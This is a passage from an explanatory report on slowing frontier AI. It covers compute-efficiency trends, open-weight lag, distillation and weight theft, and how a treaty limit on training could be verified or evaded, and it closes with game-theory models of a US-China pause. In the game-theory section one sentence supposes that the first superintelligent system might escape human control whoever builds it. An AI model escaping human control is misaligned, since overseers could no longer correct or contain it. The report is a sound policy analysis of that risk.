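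This is a problem for any rule that applies above a fixed amount of compute. If a law covered training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more, then three years later a developer could train an equally capable model with less than a twentieth of that compute, and the law would not apply. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, though, and at 14 months the developer would still need about a sixth of the original compute.

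More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and the loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

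The acceleration does not necessarily mean that training to a given level has become cheaper. A developer can reduce the loss by finding better methods or by using more compute, and only better methods make a given level cheaper to reach. Normally each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, so the curve should flatten if nothing else changes. OpenAI's acceleration may be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. On this view, the steep part of the curve is mostly a backlog, and progress should slow when OpenAI has worked through it.

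There are also doubts about the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that there was little test data and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which can affect the score. Mowshowitz still thinks the acceleration is probably real. He also points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of that improvement came from training after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and the developer rewards good results. An estimate of training costs based on pretraining loss alone can therefore miss much of what makes a model useful or dangerous.

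### How long until others catch up?

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows more directly how long a frontier ability stays with a few companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each major model's weights became public with the date a closed model first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
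| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag shows no clear trend, since Llama was about as close to the frontier in July 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in November 2026. It also grows between releases, and by 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. Raschka could compare only models that the public could use, and companies may have reached the same scores privately earlier. If so, the real delay between the first model with an ability and the first open-weight model to match it is longer than the table suggests, especially if companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

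The lag is longer for hacking. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on an index of cybersecurity skills, and it scored as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Test scores can make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is in practice. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the excitement about it in early 2025. This is surely an exaggeration. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business grow so fast.

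Some models that anyone can download for free are too large to run at home. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up some 550 gigabytes even after heavy compression, and the best gaming graphics cards hold 32 gigabytes. A server with eight data-centre chips can run it, and anyone with a credit card can rent such a server for a few tens of dollars an hour. Smaller models can run on a home computer. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. These measures mostly test short answers, so the lag for long tasks may be greater. A gaming computer would take 200,000 years to train a frontier model, but it can run a model that answers exam questions about as well as last year's best.

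### Distillation and theft

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps explain how the followers stay so close. Their developers can skip much of the expensive trial and error that produced those answers.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 compares two ways of training a model with 32 billion weights. One copy, trained by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics and programming, solved 47 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. Another copy, trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, solved 73 per cent. R1 itself, which is about 20 times as large, solved 80 per cent.

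In that case DeepSeek was copying its own model. Dodge and Hochberg say that R1 was itself almost certainly trained on Western models' outputs, against their developers' terms, but they give no evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A developer can close such accounts and hide the model's reasoning, but it still has to show paying customers the answers.

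If followers rely heavily on distillation, their lag depends on the pace of progress at the frontier. Slower progress there would leave them with less to copy, so a limit on a few leading companies might also slow the companies behind them. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. The followers also do their own research, and DeepSeek published methods that American companies then adopted.

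Theft of the weights would eliminate the lag, because the thief would have the model itself. A file of a trillion weights fits on one hard disk, and an ordinary office internet connection can transfer it in a few hours. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described 38 ways to steal weights and concluded that no developer could yet protect its models against the most capable states. The best-known leaks did not require that level of skill. Someone with legitimate access seems to have passed on LLaMA, and in January 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model.

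### Are chips like uranium?

The case for treating AI like nuclear weapons rests mostly on chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which propose controlling advanced chips the way governments control fissile material. Even critics accept part of the comparison. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) call it a "fortunate similarity" that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs, and note that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

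The figures support this for training frontier models. A run that takes 145,000 chips and the electricity of a small city is beyond the means of a terrorist group and of most governments. But the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps shrinking, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is fixed by physics. If uranium behaved like compute, the 25 kg of uranium-235 in the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantity" would fall to about 9 kg after one year and 1 kg after three, and inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller amounts. Chips are also not radioactive, so they leave no particles for inspectors to find.

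Horowitz and Kahn go further and argue that AI has no input that governments can really withhold, citing the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data that suggest $3 billion worth went through Malaysia. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be 100,000 chips, or more than two-thirds of what the example run needs. This is far more than the small-scale smuggling that Lamberth and Scharre thought a control could withstand. But the chips provide only about a twentieth of the computing power that Broadcom shipped in a single quarter, and they probably went to many buyers. Smuggling on this scale can help a follower continue developing AI, but it is unlikely to put that follower in the lead.

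The critics are right that models spread more easily than bombs, since anyone who rents a suitable server can run GLM-5.3 on the day they download it. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments might control who builds the most advanced models but could do almost nothing to stop them from spreading once they are openly released. Open-weight models trail the most advanced models by only a short time, which supports this conclusion. Klyman and Piliero also stress that most AI is privately controlled. In 2023, companies built 51 notable models and governments built two.

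Another objection is that being slightly behind matters less in AI than in nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world. AI's value rises gradually with performance, so a six-month-old model is worth only somewhat less than a new one. This makes a lead in AI less decisive, and it should make a small breach of an agreement less dangerous. But some abilities may matter only above a certain level. If a model can almost enable a beginner to make a pathogen, a slight improvement could greatly increase the harm it can do. In June 2025, Horowitz and Kahn regarded such risks as uncertain. Dodge and Hochberg point to a more recent example from hacking, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws by April 2026.

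Dodge and Hochberg draw a different conclusion from the same facts. They say that neither compute nor model weights can be subject to inspections or ceilings, so an arms control agreement with China would bind only the United States. They want Washington to use its hold on the chip supply to deny China the technology instead. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because if the American government can track chips well enough to deny them to a rival, inspectors should be able to count them at least roughly under a treaty. A treaty would be harder in one respect, because inspectors would also have to know how owners were using their chips.

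The most serious difference from nuclear technology is that peaceful and dangerous uses of AI are harder to tell apart, although critics sometimes overstate this difference. France reprocesses used fuel for its power stations, and a plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Nuclear inspectors therefore have a less clear line to defend than Klyman and Piliero suggest when they write that reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose. But inspectors can test a sample of uranium and learn whether it is 4 per cent uranium-235 or 90. With AI, as Klyman and Piliero say, a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and no test of the hardware would show which use its owner intended.

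Pachocki hopes that developers can use pretraining loss as a common measure of how advanced their models are. The loss would not show a model's purpose, and an inspector who knew only the loss could also miss a large difference in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. For comparison, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by about 14 points a year.

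## How could a limit on frontier training be verified?

Pretraining loss and test scores both describe a model incompletely, so most proposals for slowing AI would limit training compute instead. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support work on tools for "pacing", according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). This new term means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier progress without halting it. The tools would have to help inspectors find AI chips and check what their owners are doing with them.

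### How many chips to look for

Four numbers determine the compute in a training run:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. An H100 has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40 per cent utilisation a cluster of 10,000 needs about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a fifth of the estimated compute used in the largest training run of 2025. Sixteen H100s at the same utilisation do only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year.

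The table applies the formula to clusters of different sizes. The descriptions of the three larger sites come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which measures clusters in H100-equivalents, so a newer, faster chip counts as several H100s.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | What the site looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | A smallish building with a very large cooling plant, drawing 10 megawatts |
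| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | A building with the kind of cooling a hospital has, drawing 1 megawatt |
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years | A 12-metre container, drawing 100 kilowatts |
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | Two servers |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare treaty proposals that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A cheater would need 100 chips to exceed the lowest limit in 290 days, and 100,000 to exceed the highest in the same time.

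Better training methods make the inspectors' job harder every year. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, an amount of compute that 10,000 chips could supply in 290 days. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling 2.8-fold a year, as it has since 2012, training an equally capable model in the same time would take about 3,600 chips after one year, 1,300 after two and 460 after three. The site to be found would shrink from a building with a huge cooling plant to five containers. The rate is uncertain, and the range of estimates implies between 70 and 1,700 chips after three years. At any rate in that range, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same danger, and inspectors would have to cover smaller sites each time.

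### Counting the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much help they need from the inspected country. Satellite monitoring needs none, site visits need the country's permission, and some methods need rules about the hardware.

An agreement would probably start with each country declaring its data centres and the chips in them, much as states declare nuclear material to the IAEA. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) observes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, so inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin this immediately because it needs no new technology. This process would reveal where a country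 keeps its chips and how many it has. Baker's study of nuclear verification notes that nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. This reveals less than a visit does, but it depends on each chip signing its reply with a secret key. Someone who extracted the key could reply from one place while the chip was in another. Scher and Thiergart conclude that chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

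New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. AI chips depend on TSMC and ASML, and on a special kind of fast memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. Inspectors at these companies' plants could record each chip and follow it to the data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments should do this now, because it would be more robust than a complicated system of technical checks. A halt would be easier to verify, but it would end a huge trade, and companies could still train models on the chips they already have.

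Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million of these existing chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these are probably in small, legitimate data centres. But even a small error in the inventory could hide a serious violation. If inspectors accounted for 99.9 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, the missing 20,000 would be enough for two of the 10,000-chip clusters in the table.

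### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can find a large data centre without its owner's help, mainly because of its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres but has to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

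Data centres below that size don't offer this clue. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones. But the result makes sense, because a cluster of 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a supermarket or an office block.

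Electricity records could help inspectors find data centres if the power companies cooperate. Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so they could be mistaken for data centres, and one American survey found 137 cryptocurrency mines. The world had perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. It had 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts, which would be harder to pick out because millions of ordinary businesses use that much power.

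These figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide chips. A government that wanted to hide them could put them in a factory that already used a lot of power, or run them on its own generators. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. A cluster of 10,000 would exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, long before anyone had studied the satellite pictures.

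### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding a data centre doesn't show whether its owner is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed treatment of this problem. It covers uses of thousands of chips over several months, and assumes that a state is determined to cheat. It divides verification into four tasks: confirming that the declared models came from the declared training, testing whether those models meet the rules, checking that known data centres are doing nothing else, and checking that there are no hidden ones. It proposes six largely independent "layers" of verification, any one of which could in principle be enough on its own if fully developed. The table summarises them.

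| Layer | What it could catch | Risk to secrets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Programs that differ from the declared ones | A flaw could expose code and weights | Simple versions are common, but versions that rivals could trust need years of work |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | High unless the data stay on site | Early designs |
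| Sensors for power and other signals | Chip time missing from the owner's accounts | Low for the readings, higher for the follow-up checks | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know about, including hidden sites | Staff may reveal more than the violation | Could start now |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictory accounts | Questions may touch on trade secrets | Could start now |
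| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | High, since it relies on spying | In use |

The first layer would rely on the chip's own security features. Many chips can already check that they have loaded approved software, and some can produce a signed statement of the code they are running while keeping the data encrypted. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes these features as a patchwork that engineers could extend to a whole data centre. This would give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip was doing, but only if they trusted the chip. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that neither Nvidia nor the American government had built in a way to forge the statements, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a modern chip contains no hidden functions.

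Network taps avoid some of this problem because engineers can add them to existing data centres. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes one such system. A simple device on the cable calculates cryptographic fingerprints of the data passing through it. The inspecting country receives only the fingerprints, and the owner must keep the data. Inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random, and the owner must load the matching data into computers in a sealed room with no outside connection. These computers repeat the calculation and check whether the rules allowed it. Only a short verdict, in a format both sides have agreed, leaves the room. Each side relies on devices it built itself, and guards and cameras watch for tampering.

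Random checks can limit cheating even when they cover a tiny part of the work. If n checks find no violations, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3/n of the work breaks the rules. After 300 clean checks in a year at a data centre with 145,000 chips, up to 1 per cent of the work could still break the rules. That is the work of 1,450 chips, or about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times the strictest proposed limit. After 30,000 clean checks, the most that could go undetected at the same confidence level falls to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the limit. Computers would do the checking, so 30,000 is a reasonable number.

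The draft's design also depends on what happens after a check fails. A fingerprint may fail to match because someone cheated, because the software misjudged an unusual case, or because a cosmic ray changed one bit in a chip's memory. Cheating can go undetected if inspectors excuse every mismatch as a fault, but false alarms will soon wreck the agreement if they treat every mismatch as a breach. The draft therefore calls for long testing to learn which faults are normal, and a preset procedure for giving inspectors more access step by step until they find the cause.

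Engineers have only begun to build such systems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a method for recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster but does not address undeclared chips. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, asks companies and governments which claims they most need to check, because some of the tools it is building would work for several rules and others for only one. Mathematical proofs might one day replace the sealed room. Lawfare explains that one party can already run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without showing the data. The working draft treats such proofs as a backup until the techniques mature.

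Sensors would help inspectors account for how a cluster's chips are used. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. The owner declares how those hours were used, inspectors re-run samples of the declared work, and power meters show whether the chips were busy at other times. The accounts have to be very exact, because the owner could use 100,000 missing chip-hours, 1.4 per cent of the total, for about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP of secret training. Re-running the samples also requires a computer that both sides trust with the owner's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

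A simpler idea is to recognise training from its pattern of power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. It also finds that programs using more kinds of data can classify work accurately when the owner cooperates, but that nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises training as something else.

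Scher and Thiergart see more promise in physically restricting what a cluster can do. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but tightly limit the data rate in and out of the group. Because text takes up so little data, a link carrying one megabyte a second could deliver about 250,000 tokens a second to customers. During training, however, groups of chips have to exchange updates to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one full exchange is about two terabytes and would take 23 days over the same link. Inspectors would not need to see the code, but they would have to keep checking that nobody had added a cable. Methods that compress the updates or exchange them less often would weaken the restriction.

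Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the mechanisms in their survey needed years of research, although they thought engineers could design and test one secure add-on device for existing chips in less than two years. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that cheaters could get round the technical layers until there is substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is a little more hopeful, saying that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. Those few years would count from the start of that effort, which has hardly begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and British researchers, still describes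 the mechanisms as varying in maturity.

Giving inspectors more access can make up for missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked beside the staff, looked at the hardware and read the records could make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved training run unnoticed. This is plausible for a data centre where inspectors are present. But such access also gives a foreign government's employees a close view of a company's most valuable secrets, which the sealed rooms and fingerprints are meant to avoid. Inspectors must also understand what they see, and people with that expertise may be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

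### What employees could reveal

A secret project needs people who know about it, and any of them might report it. If it employs 500 people and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in time, the chance that at least one does is 39 per cent. That would be enough to deter the cheater in the earlier example, whose break-even point was 30 per cent. With 50 people, the chance is only 5 per cent. Whistleblowing, like satellite detection, is therefore less effective against smaller projects, and a project that gave much of its engineering to AI agents could be quite small.

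The chance that an employee exposes cheating also depends on who the employees are. A government can choose loyal people, watch them closely and punish their families, so a rule protecting whistleblowers means little when the government itself is cheating. An international programme could offer rewards and asylum, but employees would have to know about the offer and trust it. Inspectors can interview staff separately and compare their answers, but a small, well-prepared group may give consistent false answers. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detectors as a possible aid, but warn that governments could abuse them.

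Intelligence agencies can search for violations without anyone's consent. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, from a defector. But an agency with a spy inside a secret data centre may not want to show its evidence to other countries, and those countries may not believe its conclusions without seeing the evidence. Inspectors can best use evidence from staff and spies to decide where to look, as they did in the nuclear case. This works best when they have the right to visit at short notice.

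### A draft treaty

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies a 2025 book that makes this argument. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt dangerous progress, potentially for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

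The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, because a developer could otherwise improve an old model bit by bit. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to send the training code to a new international agency and let its staff see the data. The agency could monitor the run and stop it. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. Smaller runs would need no permission. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000 and a run of 10²⁴ about $1.4 million, so the ban would start at a very small fraction of what frontier developers spend.

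Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. Inspectors should be able to reach the site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, and would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The agency's head could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved them.

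The same council would have to approve each challenge inspection by a majority. This right is weaker than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it, though no country has ever used that right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest instead that an unusual reading from the monitoring system should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government would have to make an accusation.

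The thresholds in the draft are not quite consistent. A cluster of 16 chips, which anyone could keep at home without monitoring, would take five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. But it would take only six months to break the 10²³ limit on further training of an existing model, and 18 days to reach the size at which its owner should have asked for permission. According to the annotations, the thresholds are guesses that need more study, and the agency could lower them. However, a lower limit on cluster size would also cover many universities and small companies.

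Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI abilities, surrender the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, and open some routes to authoritarian control, though they think fewer than the present race does. They consider it technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but accept that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective. The strength of their case depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who expects AI to be merely disruptive would find a global ban on $1.4 million experiments far out of proportion.

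### Ways round a limit

A developer that cannot hide one large cluster might train a model on many small ones. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites with around 5,000 chips, which might draw only 5 to 7 megawatts each. The 145,000 chips in the earlier example would fill 29 such sites. Chips at distant sites used to work poorly together because they spent most of their time waiting for one another's updates. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets groups of chips work separately and exchange updates only occasionally. In a test with small models and eight groups, it cut communication 500-fold without making the result worse. The following year the company Prime Intellect used this method to train a model with 10 billion weights on chips spread over three continents. By a standard rule of thumb, this took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of a frontier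 run, so it doesn't prove that the method works at the frontier.

Spreading the work across more sites also gives inspectors more places to discover. If they had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovering each of 29 sites in time, they would have a 77 per cent chance of finding at least one. A state could make the chance per site much lower by using secure military bases. The draft treaty counts chips at different places as one cluster if they are networked to work together, so splitting up a cluster would not legally avoid the rules, but inspectors would still have to notice the connection.

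Developers could also get around a training limit by spending more compute on running a finished model. Daley points out that reasoning models gain abilities this way, and the point applies to every limit on training. MIRI's draft restricts research on methods for training frontier models but exempts methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts. The operator of a large monitored data centre could therefore let an existing model think for longer, or run thousands of copies on one problem, without an illegal training run.

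Running and training a model also overlap. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task before the developer adjusts its weights, so much of the computing looks like ordinary use. The draft counts these attempts as training. But an owner could record them at a permitted site and secretly adjust the weights elsewhere. If the adjustment took 10²³ FLOP, 100 chips hidden in a container could finish it in a month. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control what leaves a data centre as well as what runs inside it.

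Researchers are debating what inspectors should verify. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two goals. Inspectors could confirm that monitored chips only run approved models, which would support a complete pause on training. Or they could confirm that training stays within agreed limits, which would let some of it continue but is probably harder to check. Interest in the first goal is growing for this reason, but Lui warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to it. The warning seems right, because a check that only works during a complete pause would not help governments that want to slow training without stopping it.

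More efficient training methods are the hardest thing to inspect, because a developer may need only a whiteboard and some cheap experiments to find one. Each such method also makes every existing chip more valuable. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would exceed their limit. At the historical rate of improvement, a developer could match R1 within two years using about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the limit. R1 came out in January 2025, so those two years are almost over.

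For this reason the draft would also have countries forbid research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification, such as work on better methods for training across distant sites. Scher and colleagues compare this to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research and say they would keep the ban as narrow as possible. But those limits cover few people, most of them in secure laboratories, while machine learning has many more researchers, who publish openly and can test an idea on a rented server for a few hundred dollars. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face the free-speech objection that Bernstein raised against the encryption rules.

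A research ban would probably slow progress even if many people ignored it. Companies would close the teams that do this research, journals would reject the papers, and nobody could legally test an idea in a large training run. Some ideas that look good in small experiments fail at a larger scale, and others show their value only when tested at that scale. A limit on compute therefore also slows the search for better methods, though nobody knows by how much.

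### How well does the nuclear comparison hold?

Baker's 2023 study compared the likely obstacles to checking AI training with those that nuclear negotiators had faced, and concluded that preparation could reduce each one to a level states had managed before. For nuclear agreements, states had let inspectors into secret places, paid for regular visits to hundreds of plants and accepted unprecedented inspection powers. Baker roughly estimated that direct inspection costs for AI would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear safeguards.

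The conclusion applied only to training on large numbers of specialised chips, and it assumed that developers could not get round a limit by using ordinary chips. Engineers would first need to develop secure and affordable ways of checking chips without exposing the owner's data, and governments would need to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly when the political will arose.

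Three years later, engineers are still building the tools for the first preparation. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors will still be able to track new chips and monitor known ones as the limit falls, because they deal with each chip individually, but that the search for hidden chips will fail first. Nuclear inspectors had the same weakness, as Iraq showed in 1991, and governments responded with the Additional Protocol, 29 years after the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI inspectors could not wait that long, because the clusters they were looking for would shrink every year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues similarly argue that chemical weapons inspection rules from 1997 still largely work, while AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that inspectors would need to revise their rules continuously.

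Baker's conclusion therefore still looks reasonable for a high limit that lasts a few years. Governments could probably verify a ban on training runs that need 100,000 chips if they gave inspectors enough access. Verifying a limit that a few hundred chips could break is a different problem, and there is no example in the nuclear record of inspectors solving it.

Some researchers are working on the second preparation, the limited system that governments could expand. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that frontier companies regularly report how much compute they spend on AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Some companies already let independent evaluators work inside them, so auditing would have some precedent. Lifland argues that nearly every rule short of switching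 off the chips needs this information, including rules that don't mention compute. For example, a company that promised to delay using a new model internally could secretly run it on chips that the auditors didn't know about.

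## Would rival states sign and keep a slowdown agreement?

A limit on American companies alone would last only as long as the US government was willing to let Chinese companies catch up, so a lasting slowdown would need a deal between the two governments. Whether they would sign and keep one depends on what each expects to gain by racing, which in turn depends on how dangerous each believes AI to be.

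### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Game theorists reduce such a choice to a table. Each country either pauses or races, and each cell shows the outcome's value to the United States, then to China. The numbers here come from Gan's model of an AI pause.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| United States races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

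Whatever China does, the United States does better by racing. Its payoff is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if China pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause is worth little unless the other side can detect and punish a breach.

The payoffs rest on assumed values. Each country values survival at 1 and full control over advanced AI at 4. The two share control equally unless one races alone, in which case the racing country takes full control. Racing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A catastrophe destroys the value of both survival and control, and its probability is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while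 a country that races alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

Now suppose that one country racing alone is as likely to cause a catastrophe as two, so the probability is 40 per cent either way. Somebody might believe this because they expect the first superintelligent system to escape human control, whoever builds it. If every other value stays the same, the table becomes:

| | China pauses | China races |
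|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| United States races | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is an assurance game. The United States now does better by pausing if China pauses, but still does better by racing if China races. Each country wants to keep the agreement as long as it trusts the other to keep it. With these numbers, the United States should pause only if it thinks China is at least 67 per cent likely to pause. Inspectors have an easier job than in the prisoner's dilemma because they have to reassure a country that wants to comply rather than deter one that wants to cheat.

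The first game turns into the second when the risk from a single racing country passes 34 per cent. If the risk is the same whether one country races or both do, and it exceeds 70 per cent, a country should stop even if its rival continues, because any control it won would probably not last long enough to make racing worthwhile. These thresholds also depend on how much a country values control. If it valued control at 2 instead of 4, a 20 per cent risk would be enough to remove the gain from cheating on a partner who paused.

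Much of the disagreement about treaties is therefore about AI risk. The researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, have little reason to think that a well-informed government would want to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose an agreement, expect China to cheat. President Donald Trump's position is further from the assurance game than either table. In September 2026 he said that he worried about giving up America's edge over China and that winning would help address the risks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On that view, racing is both safer and more profitable.

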